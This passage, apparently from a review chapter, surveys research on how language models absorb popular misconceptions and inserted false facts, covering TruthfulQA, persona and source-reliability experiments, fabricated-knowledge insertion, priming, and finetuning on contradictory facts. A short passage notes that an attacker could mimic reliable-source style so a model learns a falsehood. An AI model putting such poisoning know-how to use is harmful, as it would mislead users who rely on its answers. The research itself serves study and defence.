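Frequency matching predicts that a model will repeat a popular mistake about as often as people write it. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, to look for such mistakes in real models. It defines an "imitative falsehood" as a false answer that has a high probability in the model's training text. A model gives such an answer because it has learned that text well, whereas it gets a multiplication wrong because it hasn't learned the text well enough.

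### How TruthfulQA works

The benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracies and fiction. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis, which is a common misconception. Lin and colleagues first wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tried them on the largest GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 questions. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, without testing them on the model first.

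TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes. It therefore also rates whether each answer is informative.

| | Truthful | Truthful and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness) | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| Human participant | 94% | 87% | 6% |

The human score comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes each.

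The 42% does not measure how often GPT-3 misled its users, because the questions were chosen for being likely to cause trouble. The models also gave the most probable next word every time instead of sampling, so a misconception with a probability of only 0.6 would always have come out.

### Larger models did worse, and then better

In most model families, larger models were less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family, an openly available counterpart to GPT-3, was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Small models therefore did better partly because they gave empty answers. However, larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where a model cannot gain by avoiding the question.

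Lin and colleagues had expected this result, since a model that learns its training text better should also learn the popular mistakes in it better. Several checks make it less likely that the questions instead exploited some quirk of GPT-3, such as difficulty with unusual wording. GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend, although Lin and colleagues had not used it to select questions. When they changed one to three words in a question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Paraphrasing the questions made little difference to the scores.

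The trend did not continue at every size. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, list TruthfulQA among the tasks on which performance had been seen to fall and then rise as models grew. They tested Google's PaLM models, with up to 540 billion parameters, on eleven other tasks where larger models had done worse. Performance fell and then recovered on six of these tasks, improved throughout on one, and kept falling on four.

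They suggest that a medium-sized model may be just capable enough to carry out a "distractor task", which a larger model can ignore. In the mirror example, the distractor would be completing a familiar superstition, and the real task would be describing what happens to the glass. They call this explanation speculative, and note that the problem could remain even after performance recovered, since the largest model was often no better than the smallest. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a task with the opposite pattern, in which performance improved with size and then got worse. The 2021 result therefore applies to the models of that time and is a poor basis for predicting how truthful a larger model will be.

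TruthfulQA scores have also become harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues intended the test for models that had seen none of its questions, and warned that giving models examples from it would probably overstate their truthfulness. They also published the questions and reference answers online, where later developers could collect them as training data. A good score can now reflect exposure to the test as well as general truthfulness. By 2023, researchers were deliberately training models on the questions to find out what else would change.

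### The persona hypothesis

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) found that a model that learned from true answers on some topics became more truthful on others. A model that only repeated the most common statement on each topic would not improve in this way, because a true answer about blood types would teach it nothing about the weather. They attribute the improvement to the variety of sources in web text, such as the BBC or a conspiracy website. No source is right about everything, but careful sources often share a formal style and agree on many facts. A model can predict a page better if it recognises from the opening lines what kind of source wrote it. Joshi and colleagues use *persona* to mean the features that a group of similar sources shares.

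This amounts to frequency matching within each kind of text, as with the satirical website in the Lyon example. If 90 of 100 forum posts about cracking knuckles say it causes arthritis, but only 10 of 100 medical pages do, a model that can distinguish the two kinds of text will give the misconception a probability of 0.9 in forum posts and 0.1 on medical pages. Its answer to a user then depends on which kind of text the question resembles.

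Joshi and colleagues looked for signs of this in Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA model that researchers had finetuned to follow instructions. They recorded the model's internal activity while it read each TruthfulQA question, and trained a simple classifier on that activity to predict whether the model's answer would be truthful. The classifier reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 65%, which is better than chance but far from reliable. Some of this performance may come from the questions themselves, because a question with a false premise is more likely to get a false answer.

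They then finetuned Alpaca on 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. The questions were factually unrelated, so the model could not transfer facts from one to another. As a control, they trained it on the same amount of ordinary trivia. They also tested all versions on 83 questions from a separate collection of misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

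| Finetuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| Truthful answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| Ordinary trivia | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |

Truthful finetuning also helped on categories of questions left out of the training data, and a quarter of the training examples worked as well as the full set. This suggests that the model already had much of the relevant knowledge and mainly learned which kind of answer to give. The result on the other misconceptions is weaker. Truthful finetuning improved scores there by only about five percentage points, with a margin of error of more than ten, although training on untruthful answers clearly made the model less truthful. Joshi and colleagues point out that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA,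 so a model can raise its score by learning to contradict the question.

To test whether personas in the training data cause this behaviour, they trained small networks from scratch on invented arithmetic. Each symbol had a "true" and a "false" meaning. For example, a symbol could mean addition or subtraction, so putting it between 3 and 2 could give 5 or 1. In one dataset, some sources used the true meanings at least 80% of the time for every symbol, and others at most 20% of the time. In another, each source was reliable on some symbols and unreliable on others, so no group of sources was consistently truthful.

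The model was then tested on a new source that was reliable on three symbols, and its prediction for that source was measured on a fourth. The model predicted the true meaning when its training data included a consistently truthful group of sources. Otherwise it predicted the false meaning, because the most similar source in the data had used that meaning. The network's internal activity contained both answers before it produced either. Training can therefore make a model more truthful by changing which of two answers it selects, without teaching it a new one.

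An important limit of the experiment is that the researchers chose at random which meaning of each symbol was "true". Nothing in the arithmetic marked that meaning as correct, so the network could only learn which sources tended to go together.

### Learning more from a reliable source

The persona experiments concern which answer a model selects after training. A model might also learn more from some sources than from others during training. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by finetuning Pythia, an openly available model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages.

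The researchers started with questions about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random strings. Short "definitions" then linked each string to a person. Every definition began with one of two tags, also random strings, so the model had no basis in its earlier training for favouring either tag.

In the first stage, definitions with one tag agreed with the questions and answers in the training data, and definitions with the other tag contradicted them. In the second stage, the model saw only definitions, for new strings and new people.

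| Stage | Tag | Definition | Questions and answers in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | "xyz" is Cleopatra | Fit Cleopatra, e.g. "xyz" was a queen |
| 1 | Unreliable | "abc" is Socrates | Do not fit Socrates, e.g. "abc" lived in the UK |
| 2 | Reliable | "bgn" is Darwin | None |
| 2 | Unreliable | "qwe" is Curie | None |

The researchers then asked questions about the new strings, such as what "bgn" did for a living. The model's answers matched a definition more often if that definition had carried the reliable tag. The researchers describe the difference as small but significant, and it appeared across 20 repetitions with different random strings. They call the effect *implicit meta-learning* because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

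During training, the model had practically identical losses on the two kinds of definition, so it predicted both about equally well. Yet it later answered as if the definitions were true more often for one kind than for the other. How well a model predicts a text during training therefore does not determine how much it later relies on the text's claim.

The effect depended on how well the tags predicted, in the first stage, whether a definition agreed with the questions. When each tag was right half the time, the tags made no difference, and the model learned more from definitions that agreed with the questions. When the tags were right 95% of the time, they affected learning more than agreement did. The model learned false definitions with the tag that usually marked correct ones better than it learned correct definitions with the tag that usually marked false ones.

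A test with a third tag, which the model had never seen, complicates this account. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind a string, the model did better on definitions with this new tag than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this, and the order reversed when they trained on all the data in a single stage. The two-stage effect may be partly that the model learns less from the unreliable source, and not only that it learns more from the reliable one.

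### Gradient alignment as a possible cause

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that the first stage changes how a training step on a definition affects the answers to related questions. Let *g*(definition) be the gradient of the loss on a definition and *g*(question) the gradient on a question about the same string. A small step on the definition changes the loss on the question by approximately

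change in question loss = −learning rate × *g*(definition) · *g*(question)

The dot between the gradients is their inner product, which is positive if they point in broadly similar directions. In that case, learning the definition also lowers the loss on the correct answer. If the gradients are at right angles, the model can learn the definition without getting better at the question. If two pairs of gradients have the same lengths, but the cosine of the angle between the gradients is 0.2 in the first pair and 0.1 in the second, the loss on the correct answer falls twice as much for the first pair.

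The researchers measured these angles for the second-stage definitions before the model had trained on any of them. The gradients of definitions and questions were better aligned when the definitions had the reliable tag. The gradients also appeared to be longer, which would increase the benefit. Alignment is therefore consistent with the results, but the researchers could not establish what causes the alignment.

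Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that small batches are the main cause of the difference between the tags. Earlier theoretical work found that training with small batches favours weights for which the gradients of different examples agree, and that this tendency weakens as batches grow. When they increased the batch size, the difference shrank, and it effectively disappeared when each batch contained almost the whole dataset. However, the model also did worse overall with large batches, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

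They also considered whether the model looks up the tag from memory when it answers a question. A classifier could not recover the tag from the model's internal activity in the standard version of the experiment, which makes this less likely. The model may instead have learned to read the tags as "is" and "is not". But this would not explain why it learned less from the "is not" definitions, and models in experiments from 2025 and 2026 often learned claims that a document explicitly called false.

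The effect was stronger in larger models. Among the Pythia models, it first became noticeable at one billion parameters. Size may matter because a model can detect an unreliable definition only if it has already learned, for example, that Socrates did not live in the UK. But the effect doesn't require extensive knowledge, since a weak version appeared in a small language model trained from scratch on a number puzzle. The effect also appeared in an image network.

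All these experiments used artificial data. Krasheninnikov's summary of the work (2024), posted under the paper's title, uses Wikipedia and the message board 4chan as examples, but the researchers did not test whether a model learns more from one site than the other. It is also unclear how the effect of batch size carries over to pretraining, where a batch may contain thousands of sequences but is a tiny fraction of the corpus.

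### Newspapers, novels and spelling mistakes

Experiments with random tags show that a model can learn to prefer one source over another. Pretraining might already have taught models to prefer certain features of ordinary writing. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting biographies, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects of study and employers. One might be written in the style of a newspaper and the other in the style of a novel. The researchers wrote each version in five ways, so that both appeared equally often, and finetuned Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on all of them.

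They then gave the model pairs of short statements, one from each version, and recorded which got the higher probability. The preference score is the percentage of pairs in which the first style won, so 50 means no preference.

| Comparison | Birth date | Average of the other four facts | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 80.1 | 59.9 | 63.9 |
| Newspaper over social media | 77.6 | 56.5 | 60.7 |
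| Good over poor spelling | 74.5 | 55.7 | 59.5 |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 48.3 | 50.9 | 50.3 |

A score of about 60 is a modest preference. The newspaper version won about 61 of every 100 conflicts with social media, about 11 more than expected by chance. The score counts a pair the same way whether the model slightly favours one version or is nearly certain of it. Both versions also appeared equally often, so the experiment shows that style can affect which of two equally common claims the model favours, but not that one newspaper article outweighs several social media posts.

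Birth dates account for much of the average. Without them, the preference for good spelling falls to 55.7, and on the subject of study the model favoured the poorly spelled version slightly more often. But the importance of birth dates depends on how the test statements are worded. When the researchers phrased them in the style of a novel, the newspaper's score on birth dates fell from 80.1 to 57.0, while its score on the subject of study rose from 63.7 to 83.5. The average stayed close to 64, which makes it unlikely that the model simply favoured the style that matched the test.

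Other models showed preferences in the same direction but of different strengths. The score for preferring newspapers over social media was 57.2 for DeepSeek-LLM-7B and 60.1 for Baichuan-7B, both Chinese models, and 77.3 for Pythia-6.9B. Larger Pythia models showed a stronger preference. LLaMA-2 also learned facts faster from text in newspaper and scientific styles when there was no conflicting version.

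### Creating and reversing a preference

Li and colleagues suspected that models favour formal text because its claims more often agree with the rest of the pretraining data. They tested this by creating a new preference. They began some biographies with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper. The newspapers belonged to two groups, A and B, which contradicted each other about every person.

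For some people, the training data also contained biographies without a newspaper's name. In one setting, nine of these supported group A's version for every one that supported group B's. For other people, the model saw only one biography from each group, so nothing in the data about them showed which group was right. The researchers used these people for the test.

When the extra biographies supported both groups equally, the preference score on the test people was close to 50. As support for group A grew, the model's preference for group A also grew on people with no extra evidence. The preference increased over several passes through the data and levelled off at about the tenth. It also appeared when the groups differed only in whether a volume number was above or below 1,000, so the preference could form without a fixed name as a cue.

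The same method also changed the preference for newspapers over novels. The preference disappeared when other text supported both equally, and it reversed when other text favoured the novels nine to one. This is good evidence that agreement with other text can create and change such preferences during finetuning. It is only indirect evidence about how the preferences originate, because Li and colleagues did not repeat the experiment in pretraining. The results also do not cover the separate preferences that models show between sources in a prompt.

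### Labels for useful documents

If models can learn which sources are useful, developers might help them by labelling each document with its source. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested a simple form of this in *Physics of Language Models* while measuring how many facts a model can store. They trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people and estimated the stored information in bits. Models stored about two bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about one bit per parameter after 100 exposures.

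The researchers then added "junk" until it made up seven eighths of the training text. The junk was biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, so the same person rarely appeared twice. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge. Adding one special token to the start of every useful document reduced the loss to a factor of two. With 300 exposures, the model still stored only a third as much as it did without junk, but adding the token removed the loss entirely.

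The token stands in for a domain name such as "wikipedia.org". Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding real domain names to all pretraining documents, because they think a model can learn on its own which domains are rich in knowledge. Their experiment supports this idea, but it used a cleaner signal than the web provides, because the token appeared on every useful document and on none of the junk.

The kind of junk also mattered. Junk that repeated the biographies of only 1,000 people did no harm. A likely reason is that repeated biographies soon have almost no effect on the model's weights, whereas biographies of new people keep changing them, even though the model sees most of these biographies too rarely to remember them.

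The junk differed from the useful biographies only in how often its facts were repeated. None of it was false or contradicted the useful biographies. The experiment therefore shows that labels can help a model retain repeated information, but not whether they help it reject errors.

### When the majority is wrong

The cues in these experiments reflect agreement or repetition, which often go together with truth but can also favour a falsehood. Suppose that, in the experiment with invented newspapers, the nine supporting biographies had all copied the same mistakes and the tenth was correct. The training text would be the same, so the model would still prefer group A. It would also learn less from group B about other people, even though group B had been right.

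A source that corrects a popular misconception can be in the same position. If most pages say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a medical website that denies it disagrees with the majority. A truthful persona could still help, because the website agrees with other careful sources on many other subjects. But that help disappears if newspapers and textbooks repeat the misconception too. Joshi and colleagues likewise expect that a model won't generalise truthfully in contexts where its training data contains no true statements.

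Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could gain influence in this way, because widespread repetition makes them look well supported. Someone who wants a model to learn a falsehood could also imitate the features of usually reliable sources. This might not require much. Li and colleagues found that a model favoured invented biographies written in the style of a newspaper over equally fictitious ones written in the style of a novel.

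## 2024 to 2025: inserting false facts into a trained model

Li and colleagues' biographies contradicted each other, but they described fictional people, so the model had no earlier knowledge of them to contradict. The Lyon page conflicts with something the model has already learned, that the capital of France is Paris. From 2024, researchers studied this kind of conflict by inserting false claims into trained models. Two studies from Google DeepMind found that absurd claims can have lasting effects on a model and appear in its answers to unrelated questions. Other work found that models learn contradictory facts slowly and can lose much of their other knowledge in the process.

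### Five absurd paragraphs

For *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, the Google DeepMind team wrote five false paragraphs. One claims that mammals come from Uranus and reached Earth 79 million years ago on a space toilet that killed the dinosaurs. Another claims that clouds are sheep that graze in the sky and dream of gnomes. Each paragraph has four or five keywords that make no sense in context, such as "Uranus", "79" and "toilet". Google's Gemini reworded each paragraph's two sentences about 20 times, and the team combined the results into 200 versions of each paragraph, all with the same meaning and keywords.

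They inserted these versions while finetuning PaLM-8B, a Google model with eight billion parameters, on the instructions and responses that had turned LLaMA into Alpaca. Each batch held two examples, and they occasionally replaced one with a false paragraph. Before the insertions, the model never predicted a keyword correctly. After the last insertion, they continued finetuning on ordinary examples and kept testing whether the model still predicted the keywords.

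After 200 presentations, the memory lasted for at least 10,000 further steps. After 50 presentations, or even ten, the model forgot quickly at first, but the forgetting levelled off, and it could still predict some of the keywords 10,000 steps later. In another test, the model learned to predict all the keywords in a false paragraph that appeared only once in every 1,200 batches. Some of the effect of each exposure must therefore have lasted until the next.

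The model forgot mundane and jumbled versions of the paragraphs faster than the originals. The mundane versions used the same keywords in a sensible way. For example, the counterpart to a story about the ocean floor describes a symphony at a theatre playing a piece inspired by mosaics. The team compares this faster forgetting to human memory, which tends to lose experiences that are very dull or completely incomprehensible.

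A false story may outlast a jumbled one because it contains a regular pattern, such as the link between mammals and Uranus, while a jumbled one has little more than an arbitrary word order. The mundane versions may fade because their words appear in ordinary contexts, and later training keeps adjusting the model's predictions for those contexts. The team did not test either explanation.

Five paragraphs are a small basis for a general rule about what models remember. The mundane versions were also not entirely ordinary. One describes Earth as "epistemically smaller than Uranus". The false paragraphs also persisted in PaLM models with 128 million to 24 billion parameters, in Google's Gemma-2B, and with two other finetuning datasets, but the comparison with mundane and jumbled versions comes only from PaLM-8B.

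In this study, "memory" means that the model can supply a keyword after reading the words that come before it in the paragraph. PaLM-8B might have completed the story about Uranus and still answered, when asked, that mammals evolved on Earth. The team did not test this, so the result shows that a false text can have a lasting effect on a model, but not that the model treats the text as true.

### Finding and erasing the traces

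To see where the false facts were stored, the team recorded how much training on them had changed each weight. When they undid the smallest 90% of these changes, the model could still predict the keywords. When they undid the largest 20%, it could not predict any of them. The memory therefore depended on a small share of the weights.

The weight changes from training on the false paragraphs were almost unrelated to those from the ordinary finetuning. The cosine similarity between the two sets of changes was 0.003, where 0 means they are at right angles, compared with 0.88 for two successive blocks of ten presentations of a false paragraph. This helps to explain why thousands of ordinary examples did not overwrite the false facts, but not why the mundane versions faded faster, because the team gave no figure for the mundane versions and any two unrelated changes to billions of weights are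 likely to be almost at right angles.

They also found a way to remove the false facts. Every 500 steps, they kept only the largest 15% of the accumulated weight changes and reset the others. The model still learned the instruction task well, but its accuracy on the false keywords fell to nearly zero. This worked whether a false paragraph appeared once in 800 batches or about once in 30. The false paragraphs presumably changed the weights less than the ordinary examples did. Since the procedure selects changes by size, it would probably also erase a true fact that appeared just as rarely.

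### Measuring priming

The finetuned model also used some of the new keywords where they did not belong. After training on the story about mammals from Uranus, it used "79" for the running speed of mammals, the distance they travelled and their DNA content. The false paragraphs caused much more of this priming than the mundane or jumbled versions did.

The team then studied priming on a larger scale in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. The paper uses 1,320 texts, each ending with one of 12 keywords, which are colours, places, jobs or foods. Each keyword has 110 texts, ten in each of 11 categories that range from real facts through boring stories and fantasies to random words. One text about hurricanes includes the claim that joy is the feeling people most often associate with the colour vermilion.

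The team trained a fresh copy of the model on each text. The text took one of the eight places in a batch, for 20 batches in a row when the rest of the training was instruction finetuning and for 40 when it was continued pretraining on Wikipedia. Two scores then compared the keyword's probability before and after:

memorisation score = p(keyword in its own text) after training / p(keyword in its own text) before training

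priming score = average of [p(keyword) after training / p(keyword) before training] over test phrases on the same theme

Suppose that training raises the probability of "vermilion" at the end of the training text from 0.00001 to 0.5, which gives a memorisation score of 50,000. Suppose also that its probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 after "The color of the sand typically is", a ratio of 100, and from 0.0001 to 0.002 after "The color of polluted water is", a ratio of 20. With only these two test phrases, the priming score would be the average of the two ratios, 60.

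Even with this score, "vermilion" would have a probability of only 0.01 or less after both phrases. But when the team let the models write freely, keywords with higher scores did appear more often. One model kept the correct answer but added the false one, writing that polluted water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

Priming mostly stayed within a theme. A text about vermilion affected phrases about colours much more than phrases about countries or jobs. By analogy, repeated training on the Lyon page might make "Lyon" appear in answers about other cities, but less often in answers about food. When the team inserted two texts on different themes at once, each caused as much priming as it did alone.

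### Predicting priming before training

The team tested eight properties of a text as predictors of how much priming it would cause, including its length, how easy it is to read and the model's average loss on it. The best predictor was the probability the model gave the keyword before training. Texts whose keyword had a probability below about 0.001 caused priming, and those above this level caused very little. The same threshold appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Meta's Llama, although these models differ in design and training data.

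The comparison is fair because all 110 texts with the same keyword share the same test phrases. Before training, the keyword therefore has the same probability after those phrases for all 110 texts, so any difference between their priming scores must come from the training.

This is the best experimental support so far for the view that surprising text has an unusually wide effect on a model. But a text can be surprising without being false. Only 120 of the 1,320 texts came from the category that Gemini was asked to fill with claims that contradict known facts. Another 240 came from the two categories of real facts, and most of the rest were stories or scrambled words. The threshold therefore applies to improbable words, whether or not the text is false.

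A single training step raises a word's score by almost the same amount on both sides of the threshold, so one step does not explain the threshold. The difference is larger over repeated steps. To reach a probability of 0.9, a word that starts at 0.01 needs its score raised by 6.8 relative to the alternatives, while a word that starts at 0.0001 needs an increase of 11.4.

The team considered a similar explanation, in which memorising a surprising text requires a larger change to the model, and this change spills over into other contexts. If so, texts that the model memorises faster should also cause priming faster. Over the first five training steps, the memorisation and priming scores rose together in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma. The team concluded that the mechanism "still eludes us".

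The pattern was already clear after the model had been trained on the text three times, with one presentation every 20 batches. It was much weaker when the text appeared only in the model's prompt, though still visible for a few keywords, such as "electrician". That prompt instructed the model to accept the strange story as true and describe its consequences, which encouraged it to spread the new idea.

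### Rewriting the text or pruning the update

A correlation with keyword probability does not prove that low probability causes priming, because strange texts may share other features. To test this, the team rewrote texts to make the keyword easier to predict. They took the four texts that caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 in all, and asked Gemini to lead up to the keyword with explanations and a closely related word. One original claimed that the primary colour of a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewritten version first says that the banana is a bright red-orange instead of its usual yellow, then calls this colour vermilion, which is much easier to predict after that description.

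This "stepping-stone" method reduced the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still memorised the original texts. The team also tried simple rewording and adding the consequences of each claim, but neither reduced priming as much, so the effect is unlikely to come from rewriting alone.

However, the method may have moved some of the priming to other words. It was meant to spread the surprise across the keyword and the words leading up to it, but the priming score measures only the keyword. If the model began describing sand as red-orange, the score would not include it. The team suggests adding synonyms and related terms to future versions of the measure. The rewritten text also still makes the same false claim, so less priming does not mean that the model is less likely to call a banana vermilion.

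The team found the other way to reduce priming by accident. They expected the largest changes to the weights to matter most, and when they kept only the largest 15%, both memorisation and priming survived. But when they kept only the next-largest 15%, priming fell. They then tried undoing the largest 8% of the changes and keeping the rest. In PaLM 2, this reduced priming by a median of 96%, while memorisation remained largely intact and the model predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Gemma and Llama showed the same pattern.

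This result probably differs from the earlier one, where keeping only the largest 15% of changes erased the false facts, because of what else the model was learning. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, the changes had built up over 500 steps of mostly ordinary finetuning, so a rare false paragraph contributed little to the largest ones. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, the new text was part of every batch for 20 steps and could dominate the largest changes. The pruning result also shows that a model can learn a text without spreading its keyword as widely, so how well a model remembers a false claim is a poor guide to how much the claim affects its other answers.

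### Contradictory facts take longer to learn

The Google DeepMind studies mainly examined what remained after a model had learned a text. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) also measured how much training the model needed to learn it. The study used three older models, GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. Most of its facts came from CounterFact, a collection of short statements with true and false versions, such as that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French.

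They taught each model 2,000 facts, then 1,000 new ones that didn't contradict anything it had been taught. In the contradictory condition, they then taught it 1,000 false versions of those new facts. When they finetuned all the weights until the models had learned the material, the contradictory facts took about twice as many epochs (passes through the data) as the new ones. They also tried LoRA, a form of finetuning that takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. Using the same LoRA settings for both kinds of fact, they found that the models learned the new facts but struggled with the contradictory ones.

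This agrees with the exposure calculation in the section on the standard loss, where a less likely answer needs more training to catch up. A model that has just learned that Darrieux spoke French gives almost no probability to any other language, but it has no such strong preference about a person who was absent from its training data.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found a related delay in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They finetuned a model on questions and answers, and varied the share of answers that the model did not already know. It learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. As it eventually learned the unknown answers, it became more likely to answer other questions falsely, roughly in proportion to how many it had learned. The new answers were correct, so training a model to state facts it does not know can make it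 less truthful even when those facts are true.

### Damage to unrelated knowledge

Clemente and colleagues also tested whether the models still knew the original 2,000 facts, which were unrelated to the later ones. After finetuning on 1,000 new facts, GPT-2 small still answered about 93% of the original facts correctly. Finetuning on contradictory facts reduced accuracy on the original facts far more. The table gives the percentages of correct answers after full finetuning. For the contradictory facts, the new, false version counts as correct.

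| Contradictory facts taught | Original, unrelated facts | Contradictory facts, trained wording | Contradictory facts, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7 | 100 | 57.6 |
| 100 | 23.8 | 99.8 | 43.4 |
| 1,000 | 18.2 | 99.1 | 44.2 |

After 1,000 contradictions, the model had lost about four fifths of the original facts it could still recall beforehand. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J also lost much of what they had learned. Clemente and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation in how neural networks handle contradictions. They suggest that a model should instead keep both versions of a fact with their context, as people do when they remember that Pluto used to count as a planet.

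The figures for ten facts make this conclusion less certain. Ten contradictions did at least as much damage as 1,000, which would be odd if the damage depended on how much the model had to revise. Training a small model on the same ten sentences until it has learned them could damage it regardless of their content. A test with ten new, non-contradictory facts would help settle this, but the paper reports such a test only for 1,000 facts.

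Longer training on the contradictory facts may also have contributed to the forgetting, since a model can forget more over more steps. The LoRA results suggest this isn't the full explanation, because the settings were the same for both kinds of fact and the contradictory ones still did severe damage.

It may also have mattered that the original and contradictory facts came from the same collection and had similar forms. When a model trains only on reversals of what it has just learned, the easiest way to lower its loss may be to move away from whatever answer it remembers for sentences of this kind, which would harm unrelated facts as well. This explanation would account for severe damage after only ten examples, but the experiment does not test it.

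Restricting the changes to part of the network did not solve the problem. With ten contradictory facts, changing only the 8,000 least-used neurons preserved 90.9% of the original facts, but the model learned just 2% of the new versions. Changing the 8,000 neurons most relevant to the new versions let the model learn 98.8% of them but preserved only 59.6% of the original facts. With 1,000 contradictory facts, changing only the least-used neurons preserved just 21.8% of the original facts, and the model learned 28.3% of the new versions.

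The paper's results on detection are more encouraging. A simple classifier sorted facts into familiar, new and contradictory. It was 94.7% accurate when it used the internal activity and gradients of a pretrained GPT-2, and 98.3% accurate when it used the model's output probabilities. A developer could in principle use the classifier to flag contradictory text before training on that text. But the new facts often contained invented names, such as the "Floating Academia of Zephyria", which made them easy to recognise. Like Choi's Autolearn, the classifier would also flag a correction as readily as a mistake.

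### Do firm beliefs resist change?

An informal study posted on an online forum found that the statements a model held most firmly changed the most. Its author finetuned Llama-3 models with three and eight billion parameters on tens of thousands of synthetic documents, a method that the next section covers in detail. Each set of documents supported one false claim, for example that bakers should put frozen butter in cake batter or that the result of a sum depends on where you are. A classifier then scored statements from 0 (false) to 1 (true) based on the model's internal activity.

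The value of every false claim rose. The author also tested statements that would become more or less likely if the claim were true. Those that started near 0 or 1 moved further than those near 0.5. Statements on unrelated subjects showed no such pattern, which suggests that the shift was more than random measurement error.

Part of this result follows from the scale, because a value of 0.02 can rise much further than it can fall. The direction of the changes is also hard to interpret as learning. If a model accepts a false claim, its values for the statements that the claim supports should rise, even where they were already high. Instead, low values rose and high values fell. In the larger model, the average value for the supported statements hardly changed for two of the three claims. This looks more like a loss of confidence about the whole subject than a consistent new set of beliefs.

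The same study tested whether training on false claims makes it harder to tell true statements from false ones in general. In the larger model, the average gap between the two was 0.88 before finetuning and fell to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on the three false claims. Training on neutral dialogues left the gap at 0.88, but training on correct mathematical reasoning reduced it to 0.75, so an unfamiliar kind of text may have a similar effect to falsehoods. The classifier is an imperfect measure of belief, since it gave a value of 0.85 to a false claim about a newly discovered dwarf planet before the model had trained on it.

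For the Lyon example, the study gives reason not to assume that a model's certainty about Paris will protect it against heavy training on the opposite claim. It does not show that certainty makes the model easier to mislead, because the author measured how far values moved, not how much training that took.

### Slow to learn but slow to fade

Models learn contradictory facts slowly but keep absurd ones for a long time. These findings are compatible because the first concerns how much one exposure changes the model, while the second concerns how long it retains what it has learned. One exposure to a contradictory claim changes the model hardly more than one exposure to an unfamiliar claim, although the model must change more to accept the contradictory one.

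How long the change lasts depends on what the model is trained on next. The finetuning data in the Google DeepMind experiments was a general collection of instructions. It probably contained very little about where mammals come from, and so little that contradicted the story about Uranus, some of which remained. In the experiments by Clemente and colleagues, the models trained on contradictions without seeing the original facts again, so nothing restored what they had lost. Ordinary pretraining would counteract a false page about the capital of France much more strongly, because correct statements about Paris keep appearing.

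These studies provide the least evidence about belief. Keyword recall tests whether a model can continue a text, and priming tests whether a word appears where it doesn't belong. The paraphrase test in *In Praise of Stubbornness* comes closer to testing belief, and the models did much worse on it. GPT-2 small repeated 99.1% of 1,000 false facts in their trained wording but gave the false answer to only 44.2% of paraphrases. The training destroyed most of the facts the model had learned earlier, but did not teach it to use the new ones reliably.

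The models are also a limitation, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the largest model in any of these experiments had 24 billion parameters. GPT-2 XL's size did not protect it from losing its original facts, although in the forum study the larger model's unrelated beliefs stayed more stable than the smaller model's. A model that knows more also has more related facts that a false claim can contradict, but tests using short lists of isolated statements cannot show whether this helps the model resist the claim.

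The inserted texts also made up a far larger share of each batch than any one text normally does in pretraining. The priming pattern appeared after three presentations, but in each one the text made up an eighth of the batch. Matching that share in a batch of 2,048 sequences, like those used to train OLMo, would take 256 copies of the text in each of three batches. In the experiment with five absurd paragraphs, the false text filled half of a batch, which would take 1,024 copies to match. The comparison is rough, because Adam adjusts the size of each step and the learning rates differ, but a single false page in pretraining clearly has much less influence than one presentation in these experiments.

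But a popular falsehood can appear on thousands of pages. Developers can find and remove exact copies fairly easily, but the Google DeepMind team points out that the same claim in many different wordings is much harder to remove. The team therefore used 200 phrasings of each paragraph, and the model still remembered the false facts.

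## 2025 to 2026: training on documents that state or flag a false claim

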